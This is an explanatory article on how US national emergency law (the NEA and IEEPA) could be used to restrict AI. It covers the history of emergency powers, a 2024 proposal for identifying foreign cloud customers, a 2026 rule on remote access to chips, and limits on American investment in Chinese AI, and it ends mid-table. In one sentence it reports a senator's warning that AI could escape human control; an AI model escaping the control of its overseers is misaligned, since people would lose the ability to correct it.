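# National emergency declarations as a legal route to restricting AI in the United States

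## What does a declaration of national emergency allow a president to do?

Declaring a national emergency allows a president to use powers that Congress has written into various statutes for emergencies. Two laws matter most for AI. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 (NEA) sets out how a president declares, renews and ends an emergency, but grants no powers itself. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the statute presidents use most often after a declaration, lets them block or regulate transactions with a foreign interest. It is the main legal basis for American sanctions.

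On December 2, 2026, Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, called AI a national emergency in a speech on the Senate floor. The speech changed no law, and only the president can declare an emergency under the NEA, as Gioino pointed out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (2026). In the passages that The New Republic quoted in *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”*, Sanders instead demanded "bold action from Congress". He warned that AI could escape human control, and Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) lists jobs, privacy, children and democratic institutions among the other things he thought it threatened. His remedy is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which he wrote with Representative Greg Casar of Texas. It would outlaw superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people, and halt development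 of other advanced AI until there are new rules to make it safe. The Senate held no vote after the speech, and the bill has been in the Senate Commerce Committee since September. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

If the president had used the same words in a formal proclamation, they would have had legal effect, but the proclamation alone would not have paused or banned anything. It would have made emergency powers in existing statutes available, and the president would then have had to find a statute whose terms cover AI.

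### Where the powers came from

IEEPA descends from the Trading with the Enemy Act (TWEA), one of 22 statutes Congress passed between 1916 and the end of 1917 that let President Woodrow Wilson take control of private property for the war effort. *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024), a report from the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress, traces TWEA's history. Section 5(b), the part that lasted, let the president investigate, regulate or prohibit dealings in foreign exchange, exports of gold and transfers of credit, except credit for transactions carried out wholly within the United States.

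Franklin Roosevelt was the first president to use section 5(b) in peacetime. On March 6, 1933, in his first act as president, he cited it to suspend all transactions at every American bank for four days. His authority was doubtful because the country was not at war and the transactions were mostly domestic. Herbert Hoover's attorney general had considered the same idea and found only a "shoe string" of legal support. Three days after Roosevelt's order, Congress extended section 5(b) to any period of national emergency that the president declared. The House had no copies of the bill, so members listened to the Speaker read a draft aloud, then passed it after 38 minutes of debate.

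For the next four decades presidents left old declarations in force and used them to justify new measures. Harry Truman declared an emergency in December 1950 to sanction North Korea and China. His successors cited the same emergency to sanction Vietnam, Cuba and Cambodia. In 1968 Lyndon Johnson used it to limit American companies' direct investment abroad because he wanted to improve the balance of payments, which had no obvious link to Korea.

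After Vietnam and Watergate, the Senate set up a special committee under Frank Church and Charles Mathias to study emergency powers. The committee found that the country had technically been in a state of emergency since March 1933. Four separate declarations were still in force, and at least 470 statutes delegated emergency powers to the executive with no time limit. Mathias observed that most Americans had lived their whole lives under emergency government. A House committee then examined the Trading with the Enemy Act (TWEA). It complained that presidents did not have to consult or report to Congress, that emergencies had no time limit, that the economic powers had no stated bounds, and that presidents' use of those powers rarely had much to do with the emergency they had declared.

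Congress responded in two stages. The NEA, enacted in September 1976, ended the powers that rested on the old declarations, effective two years later, and set a procedure for new ones. It left section 5(b) in place for the time being because too much of American sanctions and monetary policy depended on it. In December 1977 Congress confined TWEA to wartime and passed IEEPA for peacetime emergencies. IEEPA is narrower in a way that matters for AI. Roosevelt had used section 5(b) to close domestic banks, but IEEPA's clause on bank transfers applies only to the extent that a foreign country or foreign national has an interest in them.

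Presidents had declared 69 emergencies under IEEPA by January 2024, and Casey and colleagues found that such emergencies often last nearly a decade. By contrast, the House committee that drafted IEEPA wrote in its report that emergencies are "by their nature rare and brief".

### The steps, from declaration to renewal

Under section 1621 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, the president can declare a national emergency without congressional approval. The president must immediately send the proclamation to Congress and publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

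Next, the president must specify the statutory provisions under which he or other officials will act. Section 1631 bars the use of any emergency power until he does. He can specify them in the declaration or in a later executive order, which he must also publish and send to Congress. George W. Bush's proclamation of September 14, 2001, for example, declared an emergency over the terrorist attacks and listed six sections from the title of the Code on the armed forces and three from the title on the Coast Guard. If a president declared an emergency over AI without naming a statute, the declaration would, like Sanders's speech, give him no emergency powers to use.

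Presidents often declare an emergency and impose restrictions under it in a single order. On May 1, 2020, Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13920, on equipment for the electricity grid. He found that foreign adversaries were exploiting weaknesses in the grid, declared a national emergency over that threat and cited IEEPA as his authority. The order prohibited Americans from acquiring or installing grid equipment in which a foreign country or national had an interest, if the Secretary of Energy determined that a foreign adversary's supplier was involved and the risk was too high. The secretary had 150 days to write the detailed rules. A president could likewise declare an emergency and ban AI models or chips in one order, and the ban could take effect without the usual public consultation on a draft rule.

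Reporting comes after the fact. The president and the agencies must keep an index of significant orders and rules and send them to Congress promptly. The president must also report what the emergency has cost, within 90 days of the end of each six-month period (section 1641). IEEPA adds duties of its own. The president must consult Congress before acting "in every possible instance", a phrase that leaves a good deal of room. Whenever he uses the powers he must immediately report five things:

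- the circumstances that called for action
- why he believes they amount to an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad
- what he will do, and under which powers
- why he believes the action is necessary
- which foreign countries it concerns, and why

Follow-up reports are due at least every six months. Congress receives all of this paper and does not have to approve any of it.

The yearly renewal requirement was meant to stop emergencies from continuing indefinitely, as they had since 1933. Under section 1622(d) of the U.S. Code, an emergency lapses on its anniversary unless the president publishes a continuation notice and sends it to Congress within the 90 days before that date. These notices are brief. Presidents issued one for the September 11 emergency every year from 2002 to 2023, and the reason given in the 2023 notice was essentially that the terrorist threat continues. In January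 2026, Trump extended his emergency over energy supply for a year without further explanation (Diamond 2026, *One Emergency After Another*). The oldest IEEPA emergency dates from the Iran hostage crisis of 1979.

A president can also end an emergency at any time by proclamation. Joe Biden ended Trump's emergency over the southern border on his first day in office, five days after Trump had renewed it. Congress can end one too, but only by joint resolution, which the president can veto.

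### What counts as an emergency, and what it unlocks

Congress did not define "national emergency" in the NEA. The Congressional Research Service's *Definition of National Emergency under the National Emergencies Act*, a 2019 legal note, describes how a court might handle the omission. The court might give the words their ordinary meaning, treat the matter as a political question that judges do not decide, or take the silence as a sign that Congress left the definition to the president. It might also avoid the subject and ask only whether the statute the president relied on permits what he did. WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate*, a public radio report, says that in practice something is an emergency if the president says so.

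Before 2019, presidents rarely declared emergencies outside IEEPA. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, counts five such declarations, all responses to sudden events such as Hurricane Katrina. In 2019 Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall after Congress had refused the money, and said, "I didn't need to do this." In the first eight months of his second term he declared nine emergencies, including those under IEEPA, compared with Biden's 11 in four years. Goitein judges that none of the nine answered a true emergency, but she is an advocate who directs a program at the Brennan Center for Justice, a progressive law and policy organization that wants tighter limits on these powers. The counts don't depend on her judgment, and they suggest that a president could call AI an emergency without much difficulty. Sanders's speech suggests that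 some of the president's opponents would agree.

The Constitution gives the president no express emergency powers, so a declaration unlocks only the powers that statutes provide. The Brennan Center's list, the standard one, identifies 137 statutory powers that may become available when a president declares a national emergency and another 13 that become available when Congress declares one. Both 137 and the combined total of 150 are in circulation; Elena Chachko, writing on the legal blog Notice & Comment, refers to roughly 150 provisions. Casey and colleagues counted 117 emergency statutes under the National Emergencies Act in January 2024, presumably because they divided the provisions differently.

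The powers cover subjects from troop deployments to farming. Some are alarming, including one to shut down or take over communications facilities. Others are more routine. Trump's COVID-19 proclamation of March 2020, for example, relied on a section of the Social Security Act that let the health secretary waive certain Medicare and Medicaid rules. Some powers require more than a declaration, but Diamond estimates that nearly 100 of the provisions have no meaningful condition beyond it. One of these, in the Defense Production Act, waives limits on the president's power to direct investment in domestic industry. Trump made that waiver available by declaring an energy emergency.

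The 137 emergency powers do not cover everything a president might want to do. In 2025 Trump was controlling the Washington, D.C., police force under a separate law with a 30-day limit. He said he would declare a national emergency to keep control if Congress did not extend it. Goitein responded that none of the 137 powers concerns that police force, so a declaration would not have helped him. A president who wanted to restrict AI could likewise declare an emergency easily, but would still need a statute that authorizes the restriction.

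### IEEPA's two main clauses

After declaring an emergency, a president who wants to impose economic measures nearly always uses the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Unlike the provisions that need only a declaration, IEEPA sets its own tests, in two sections of the U.S. Code.

Section 1701 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code allows the president to act against a threat that is "unusual and extraordinary" and endangers the country's economy, its foreign policy or its national security. The threat must have its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States", and the president must have declared a national emergency over that particular threat. National security, foreign policy and the economy together cover almost any serious worry about AI, from cyberattacks to mass unemployment. The requirement of a foreign source is harder to meet, because many of the most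 capable models come from companies in California.

Under section 1702, the president may investigate, block, regulate, direct and compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit the acquisition, holding, use, transfer, import or export of property, or any transaction involving it. Blocked property is frozen, meaning the owner keeps title but can do nothing with it. These powers apply only to property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest", and only where the person or the property is subject to American jurisdiction. The president can therefore give orders to an American company, as long as the transaction involves a foreign interest. How far these powers extend to an American company training a model in the United States is the most contested point in the subject.

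IEEPA does not list tariffs among the president's powers, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the worldwide tariffs that Trump had based on it. Congress added the power to confiscate property outright in 2001. The president can use it only during armed hostilities or after an attack on the United States, and only against the property of foreigners whom the president holds responsible for the hostilities or attack.

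Section 1702 of the U.S. Code gives the president two less conspicuous powers that could help a government monitor an industry without stopping it. The president can require any person to keep full records of the transactions the section covers and to provide them under oath before, during or after the transaction. The president can also use licenses to permit particular dealings, on conditions, within a class that is otherwise forbidden. A company that complies in good faith is legally protected, so a customer could not successfully sue it for breaking a contract that an order had forbidden it to perform.

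Four things lie outside the president's reach under IEEPA:

- personal communications that transfer nothing of value
- donations of goods such as food and medicine to relieve suffering, unless the president makes certain findings
- information and informational materials crossing the border in either direction
- transactions that ordinarily go with travel

Congress added the informational-materials exception, also called the Berman Amendment, in 1988 and widened it in 1994 to cover materials "regardless of format or medium of transmission". The law's examples include compact disks and news wire feeds. Congress did not have in mind the weights of a neural network, the long lists of numbers that make up a trained model, and it is an open question whether they count as informational materials.

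### Penalties

Anyone who violates an order or rule under IEEPA, or who attempts, conspires to commit or causes a violation, faces a civil penalty of up to a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The statute sets the fixed sum at $250,000, and agencies normally raise it each year for inflation. The Treasury Department's rule in the Federal Register (2025) set it at $377,700 from January 15, 2025, and that figure still applies. The yearly adjustment depends on October's consumer price data, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics could not produce for 2025 because of the government shutdown. Vought (2026), in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, therefore told agencies to keep using the 2025 amounts.

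For AI companies the fixed sum hardly matters. On an unlawful $50 million contract for computing power, the ceiling would be $100 million.

Willful violations are crimes under Section 1705 of the U.S. Code, which sets a maximum fine of $1 million and allows individuals to be imprisoned for up to 20 years. Under the NEA, penalties already incurred still apply after the emergency ends.

### A new emergency or an additional step

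A president who wants to use IEEPA against a new problem can either declare a new national emergency, as Trump did for the electricity grid, or sign an order that takes "additional steps" under an emergency already in force. In March 2003, Bush used the second kind of order to confiscate Iraqi government funds held in the United States. He amended that order in 2004, and its text now refers to an emergency he declared two months after first signing it, so a president can evidently change which emergency an order relies on.

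An additional-steps order spares the president from announcing a new crisis and defending that description. It needs no annual renewal of its own and lasts as long as he keeps renewing the parent emergency. But the new measure must address the original threat. Under section 1701(b), the president may use IEEPA only for the threat over which he declared the emergency, and "any new threat" requires a new declaration. That rule seems to respond to episodes such as Johnson's 1968 investment controls, which rested on a declaration about Korea. Congress gave no test for distinguishing a new threat from a new aspect of an old one, however, so the president decides first.

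Presidents have used both forms on AI. The limits on American investment in Chinese AI began with a new declaration. The proposed rule on identifying foreign cloud customers came from an additional-steps order under the emergency that Barack Obama declared over foreign hacking in 2015.

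## How did an emergency over foreign hacking become a plan to identify cloud customers who train AI?

Barack Obama declared the emergency on April 1, 2015, in Executive Order 13694. He found that hacking by people wholly or largely outside the United States was an unusual and extraordinary threat, and he let the Treasury Department freeze the property of those responsible for the most serious hacking, such as attacks on critical infrastructure and the theft of trade secrets. The order had nothing to do with AI. Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden each added to it without declaring an emergency over AI, and by January 2024 the Commerce Department was proposing that American cloud companies report foreigners who trained large AI models on their machines.

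### One emergency, three additions

Obama made the first addition himself in December 2016, when he signed Executive Order 13757 after Russian interference in that year's presidential election. The order let the Treasury sanction people who tampered with information to interfere with elections, and its annex named Russia's military intelligence agency and domestic security service, among others. As before, the government identified specific culprits and froze their property.

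Trump's addition differed because it put duties on American companies that had done nothing wrong. Executive Order 13984, which he signed on January 19, 2021, his last full day in office, concerned Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS), the renting out of computing power, storage or networks over the internet. This is the ordinary form of cloud computing that developers use to train AI, but the worry at the time was about hackers renting servers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the proposed rule that eventually came out of the order, describes how a hacker abroad rents an American server, attacks from it, and moves to another before investigators can get the records. Some hackers rent through foreign resellers, who may not know who their customers are.

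Trump therefore directed the commerce secretary to propose a know-your-customer rule, which requires a business to verify its customers' identities and keep records of the checks. IEEPA's record-keeping power suits such a rule well because a foreigner's cloud account is a transaction with a foreign interest. The secretary had 180 days to propose the rule. The department asked for general comments in September 2021, received 21, and did not propose a rule until two years and four months later.

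Biden first applied the 2015 hacking emergency to AI in Executive Order 14110, his October 30, 2023 order on AI policy. The order's better-known reporting requirement, for American developers, rested on the Defense Production Act, but its measures on foreigners relied on the hacking emergency. In Section 4.2(c), Biden found that "additional steps" were needed to deal with that emergency and gave the commerce secretary 90 days to propose new rules. American IaaS providers would have to report any foreign person who dealt with them to train a large AI model that could be useful for hacking, and they would have to cut off foreign resellers that did not make the same reports. Section 4.2(d) extended the identity checks to the customers of foreign resellers.

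On January 29, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, published one proposal covering both presidents' instructions.

Biden needed to link AI training to hacking because IEEPA requires a new declaration for a new threat. The link was reasonable enough, since a foreign hacker could train a model on rented American chips and then use it to automate attacks. But because of that link, the reporting duty covered only models that could aid or automate "malicious cyber-enabled activity". If a foreign laboratory had rented American chips to train a model that could design pathogens but not hack, the provider would not have had to report it. In practice, the largest general-purpose models can do some of both, so the gap may have been small.

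### Whom the proposed rule covered

The definition of an IaaS product was broad, covering any service that provides processing, storage, networks or other basic computing resources on which customers can run software they choose. It included free trials, virtual servers (where many customers share a machine) and "bare-metal" servers (where one customer has a whole machine). BIS thought the definition would also cover content delivery networks, proxy services and services that translate domain names into network addresses, but not the sale of domain names.

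A provider was any "United States person" offering such a product. The term covers citizens, permanent residents, companies organized under American law, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. American resellers also counted as providers, but foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies did not. Several commenters had argued in 2021 that including the subsidiaries would go beyond Trump's order. A foreign reseller was a foreign person who opened an account with an American provider to resell some or all of the capacity.

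Each provider would have had to write and run a customer identification program. It would first have to determine whether each customer was foreign, which in effect means asking everybody. For foreign customers it would then collect, at a minimum, a name, an address, the means and source of payment, an email address, a telephone number and the IP addresses from which the customer uses the account. If the customer was a company, the provider would also have to identify its beneficial owners, meaning individuals who exercise substantial control over it or own at least 25 percent. BIS would have let providers choose how to verify identities, as long as they formed a "reasonable belief" about who each customer was. The program would have to state when the provider would refuse, restrict or close an account if it could not form that belief.

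Providers would keep the records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account, and certify their programs to the department every year. They would also be responsible for their foreign resellers. If an American provider learned that a reseller was not running a proper program and had not fixed the problem, the provider would have 30 days to end the relationship.

A provider could be exempted from the identification program by setting up an approved scheme to detect and deter abuse of its services, but it still had to file the reports on AI training.

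### How a foreign training run would have worked

Suppose a Chinese company wants to train a model on 120,000 Nvidia H100 chips that an American cloud provider owns in a Virginia data center. Before opening the account, the provider collects the company's details, finds out who owns and controls it, and verifies their identities. So far, the procedure is the same as for a foreigner renting one small server for a website.

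Next, the provider has to decide whether it must report the model. The proposed definition started with any model that has "the technical conditions of a dual-use foundation model" or other "technical parameters of concern". A dual-use foundation model is one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The model must also have capabilities that could help with hacking, and the listed capabilities range from finding software vulnerabilities to spreading disinformation. Nobody can check most of this before the model exists, so BIS proposed that a model would count if it met certain technical conditions. BIS would publish those conditions later, in interpretive rules it could update as the technology changed. They might include an amount of computing power, but the proposal gave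 no figure.

Biden's order set interim criteria, to apply until Commerce chose its own. They covered a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations) and ran on a cluster in a single data center, with very fast internal connections, that could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations per second. An H100 peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second in a number format common in training, so the Chinese company's cluster could reach about 1.2 × 10²⁰. Running at 40 percent of that peak for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds), it would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, so the training run would meet both criteria.

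If the two companies sign on March 1 and the provider knows what the chips are for, it must report to the department by March 16, within 15 calendar days. The report would contain:

- the customer's identity, ownership, payment details and contact information
- the estimated number of operations in the training run
- the expected start and finish dates
- training practices, including which chips do most of the work
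- the arrangements for protecting the trained model's weights, and any unauthorized access to weights or source code in the past four years

If the company had rented through a reseller in Singapore, the reseller would have reported to the American provider by March 16, and the provider would have passed the report on by March 31. BIS could then ask follow-up questions, each to be answered within 15 days.

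Once the provider had filed its report, the Chinese company could have gone ahead with the training without anyone's permission, and the reporting section gave the government no power to halt it. Officials would have learned which foreigners were training large models in American data centers, but they would have needed other powers to act on that information.

BIS tried to close some obvious loopholes in the reporting duty. An American company that invested in a foreign AI developer partly through computing credits would have to report if it had reason to believe the developer would use the credits to train a covered model. A training run that started out too small to count would become reportable if later changes gave the provider reason to think it would qualify. "Knowledge" would include awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not avoid the duty by choosing not to investigate.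 A provider that failed to report would face the ordinary IEEPA penalties.

### The special measures

Trump's 2021 order gave the secretary the power to stop a customer, using either of two "special measures". The first let the secretary forbid or put conditions on accounts for foreign persons in a country where a significant number of people offer American IaaS products that hackers use, or obtain such products for hacking. The second let the secretary do the same to the accounts of a particular foreign person with a pattern of offering or obtaining products in this way.

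Before acting, the secretary had to consult the departments of State, Treasury, Defense, Justice and Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence, and weigh the harm to American providers and to legitimate business. A measure would last up to 365 days unless the secretary published an extension. The proposal was inconsistent about when a measure would take effect. Its introduction gives 30 days after publication, while the text of the rule allows providers at least 180 days to comply.

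A special measure against a whole country could in principle have closed American cloud services to everyone in it, but the secretary could impose one only in response to hacking. A foreign company that trained an enormous model and hacked no one would have given the secretary no grounds for a special measure, even with a training report on file. For anyone hoping to restrict AI development, this is the main weakness of the 2024 plan, because its AI provisions only allowed the government to gather information.

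### What the comments objected to

The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure businesses, told the department it had "grave concerns" about the proposal. It expected harm to a wide range of companies, to users around the world who value the privacy of their personal and commercial information, and ultimately to national security. The proposal did affect a wide range of companies, because its definition of IaaS covered far more than the few that can host a large training run. The privacy complaint also had a basis, since a provider would have had to hold identity records on all its foreign customers. Its annual certification would also have had to describe the tools it uses to detect large training runs, which are hard to detect without monitoring, to some extent, what customers do.

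Other commenters feared losing business if honest AI developers moved to foreign cloud providers to avoid the checks, according to *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. Some companies said they already had measures against abuse and thought more would only add expense. A few wanted BIS to drop the disclosure requirements, and others asked it to cover fewer products and providers.

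BIS estimated the total cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million, and the number of affected companies at between 25 and 1,837. The upper figure for companies includes every telecommunications reseller in the country, though BIS conceded that most of them probably don't resell cloud computing. BIS's estimate that a training report would take 20 minutes looks optimistic, given the questions about past break-ins and the security of model weights.

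The most serious objection was that the rule would not work. In *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, agreed with the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American servers but argued that flaws in the proposed methods would make them ineffective. Commenters had similarly warned BIS in 2021 that hackers could get around identity checks. This seems right for small accounts, since a criminal who steals data can presumably also steal an identity. The objection is much weaker against the training reports, because renting 100,000 chips for a month involves negotiations and a very large payment. The provider will know quite a lot about the company renting them, though a front company could still hide who the real customer is.

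The definition of a reportable model was also too loose. Without the promised technical conditions, providers would have had to guess the capabilities of models their customers had not yet trained, with civil and possibly criminal penalties for guessing wrong. A published computing threshold would have removed most of the guesswork. Leaving it out made some sense because any number would soon be outdated, but companies then had to comment on the reporting duty without knowing how many of their customers it would affect.

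### What is left of the plan

Akin Gump expected BIS to issue a final rule, but BIS had not done so when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. The AGORA policy database's entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, based on a copy from March 2025, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted. BIS seems to have published neither a final rule nor a notice withdrawing the proposal since then. American cloud providers have no duty under the proposal.

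Most of the legal basis for the plan remains. Trump did not revoke his own 2021 order, and in March 2026 he continued the hacking emergency for another year, to April 2027. The commerce secretary is therefore still instructed to write the identity rule and the special measures. The training reports have a weaker legal basis because Biden's order, which called for them, has been revoked. The department might argue that the 2021 order is enough, since BIS cited that order, but not Biden's, among its legal authorities for the proposed regulations. It would be simpler for the president to sign a new order under the hacking emergency to restore section 4.2(c) of Biden's order.

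### The remote-access rule of November 2026

When BIS returned to the issue of rented computing in November 2026, it relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) instead of the emergency. ECRA is the permanent law behind American export controls and does not require an emergency declaration.

The problem had also changed after BIS began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Chinese companies that could not buy the chips appeared to be free to rent them in other countries. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose quickly up the list of importers of advanced American chips as companies built data centers there to sell computing power to China. (Smugglers probably sent some of the chips to China as well.) BIS set out to end this with an interim final rule, which takes effect before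 the public comments on it. The rule came into force on November 19, 2026, and comments are open until January 19, 2027.

The official documents call the hardware "super intelligence" chips, using the term to mean artificial intelligence rather than AI that surpasses people. The rule itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), explains in a footnote that a recent executive order substitutes "super intelligence" for "artificial intelligence".

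Under the rule, anyone who exports advanced chips, or moves them within or between foreign countries, needs a license if they know the chips are going to a data center that gives certain companies more than a set amount of computing power. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or in one of the 22 countries under an American arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran. BIS decides on applications case by case. Renting computing power to run a model counts the same as renting it to train one, but the rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops.

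The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of a chip's power. The measure is the number of operations a chip can perform, in trillions per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 15,832 units. The National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s, or four racks of Nvidia's more recent GB300 system, pass the threshold. Biden's interim test for foreign training runs required a cluster about 130 times as powerful. The law firm WilmerHale calls the new threshold notably low in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

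Splitting the work between buildings does little to help these companies avoid the license requirement, because BIS adds up the capacity they receive across "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads as a single system. Jones Day, another law firm, notes in *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) that a license is also required when somebody else rents the chips and uses them to train or supply models for a covered company.

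The 2024 proposal required a cloud provider to identify its own customers. Now a company selling chips to a data center must obtain information about how the data center screens its customers, including whether anyone in China or another listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data center doesn't supply enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the forbidden use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. The seller must also warn the buyer that a later change of use could require a license (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). So a Malaysian data center that bought its chips for local customers would need a license before renting more than the threshold amount to a Chinese company. Data centers that were already doing this have 90 days from November 19 to get one.

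The new rule does not cover the Chinese company with 120,000 chips in Virginia, because nobody has exported the chips. BIS regulates exports and movements within foreign countries, and the rule refers throughout to foreign data centers. The 2024 proposal addressed this case, and nothing has replaced it. BIS therefore requires a license for 758 chips in Malaysia that serve a Chinese company, but neither the 2026 rule nor the unfinished 2024 one requires even a report on a far larger cluster in Virginia that serves the same company.

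### Does export law cover rented computing?

It is not clear that ECRA allows all of this. Export controls traditionally apply to goods, software and technical information that cross a border. A customer in Beijing who uses a chip in Malaysia receives the results of calculations, but the chip stays there. BIS itself took this view in an advisory opinion of January 2009 and again in 2014, as Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts. The agency reasoned that a seller of computing capacity ships nothing to the user.

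BIS has since made its own position awkward by supporting the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would add remote access to ECRA alongside exports and transfers. Under the bill, foreign entities would need a license to use controlled items through a cloud network (Bloomberg Government, *H.R. 2683, Remote Access Export Controls*, 2026). The House passed it in January 2026, and in June Representative Mike Lawler of New York offered it again as an amendment to a larger bill. Lawler's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) defines remote access broadly enough that it would seem to include chips inside the United States. The bill has not become law. WilmerHale points out that BIS pressed for it, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority, and then issued the rule without it.

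Most of the rule covers hardware, which helps the government's case. BIS requires the license to export or transfer a chip, and a court would probably find that familiar, because BIS has long restricted exports based on what the buyer will do with the goods. The rule is harder to defend when a data center that has owned its chips for years takes on a new customer. BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer" within the country, although the chips do not move and their owner stays the same. Some data centers must get a license within 90 days, but WilmerHale could not find any specific prohibition in the regulations that this license would lift.

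BIS also maintains that a 2023 rule on exports "for" a Chinese company already covered data centers abroad where such a company used more than half of the computing power, and it wants companies that broke that rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about earlier deals significant but contestable. Companies that relied on the 2009 opinion have a good reason to contest them.

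There are also signs of disagreement inside the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Agencies don't normally attribute their regulations to other parts of the government, and WilmerHale takes the statement as evidence of a split over whether to issue the rule at all.

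If a court decided that ECRA does not cover computing as a service, the president could turn back to IEEPA. Its wording fits better, because a Chinese company's contract to rent American-owned chips looks like a transaction with a foreign interest whether or not anything crosses a border. IEEPA applies only to people and property under American jurisdiction. That limit is no obstacle when the data center is in Virginia, but it could be one in Malaysia, where a local company may own the data center and BIS's claim to authority rests on the American chips inside.

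## How did an emergency order come to limit American investment in Chinese AI?

On August 9, 2023, Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14105*. In it he declared a new national emergency over China's progress in sensitive technologies and told the Treasury Department to ban some American investments in Chinese AI, computer chips and quantum computing, and to require reports of others. Unlike the proposal on cloud customers, the investment limits became a final rule, which has applied since January 2, 2025. In December 2025, Congress wrote the limits into a statute that does not depend on a national emergency.

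### Why existing law missed the money

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies, reviewed foreign investment coming into the country, mainly mergers and acquisitions that could give a foreigner control of an American business. It had no authority over an American fund buying part of a company in Beijing. Under export controls, a fund also generally needed no license to give a Chinese start-up only money and business advice.

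Members of Congress had wanted to regulate outbound investment since 2016. Early proposals for the 2018 law that strengthened CFIUS would have done so, but negotiators weakened or dropped those parts, partly under pressure from business, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026). Congress tightened export controls instead. Members have since offered competing proposals, including a duty to report investments, bans in key sectors, sanctions on particular companies, and a "reverse CFIUS" that would review outbound deals one by one. Several attempts at legislation had failed by the time Biden acted, according to the law firm Blank Rome.

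### The emergency Biden declared

Biden identified the threat as "advancement by countries of concern in sensitive technologies and products" that matter to those countries' military, intelligence, surveillance or hacking capabilities. An annex lists one such country, China, together with Hong Kong and Macau. Biden also found that certain American investments "risk exacerbating this threat".

This reasoning fits easily within IEEPA. The threat comes from abroad, as the statute requires, and an American who buys shares in a Chinese company is dealing in property in which foreigners have an interest. Biden only had to find that the Americans' money might make a foreign threat worse, even if the Americans were not a threat themselves. Unlike Johnson in 1968, he declared a new emergency for the purpose.

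The concern extended beyond money to the other benefits a well-known American investor brings. Biden's order lists prestige, help with management, contacts with other investors and skilled staff, access to markets, and easier fundraising later. The Treasury therefore aimed its rule at venture capital and joint ventures and exempted most ordinary stock purchases.

Biden could have used the order to prohibit investments immediately, but he instead told the Treasury to consult the public first. The final rule took effect almost 17 months after he declared the emergency.

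### Whom and what the rule covers

The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024), 31 CFR Part 850, applies to American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, to companies organized under American law and their foreign branches, and to anyone in the United States. An American parent company must also report certain investments by foreign companies it controls and take "all reasonable steps" to prevent those companies from making prohibited investments. An American who is a director or executive of a foreign fund may not approve a deal that would be illegal for an American, but can comply by recusing himself from the decision.

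A company counts as Chinese if it has its headquarters or main place of business in China, Hong Kong or Macau, if it is incorporated there, or if Chinese owners hold at least half of it. A start-up registered in Singapore still counts as Chinese if its managers run it from Beijing. A holding company elsewhere can also count if Chinese companies doing work covered by the Treasury's rules account for most of its revenue, profit or spending.

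The rule applies to several ways of putting money into such a company:

- buying shares, or instruments that can turn into shares
- lending on terms that give the lender a share of profits, a board seat or similar rights
- setting up or expanding a business in China that will do the restricted work
- forming a joint venture with a Chinese partner to do it
- investing in a foreign fund that is likely to put money into Chinese chips, quantum technology or AI, if it then makes a covered investment

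The rule exempts publicly traded shares and American mutual funds and index funds, unless the investor gets more than the usual rights of a minority shareholder. So an American can buy listed shares in a Chinese company that trains very large models but can't invest in a private competitor. Passive investors in a venture fund are exempt if they commit no more than $2 million or have a binding promise that the fund won't use their money for covered deals. The rule also exempts shares that employees receive as pay, and payments under binding commitments from before January 2, 2025. The Treasury secretary can exempt other deals in the national interest.

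### The tests for AI

The rule sorts investments by what the Chinese company's AI system is for and how many operations went into training it.

| AI system the Chinese company develops | American investment |
|---|---|
| Designed only for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or intended by the company for such use | Banned |
| Trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Banned |
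| Trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA | Banned |
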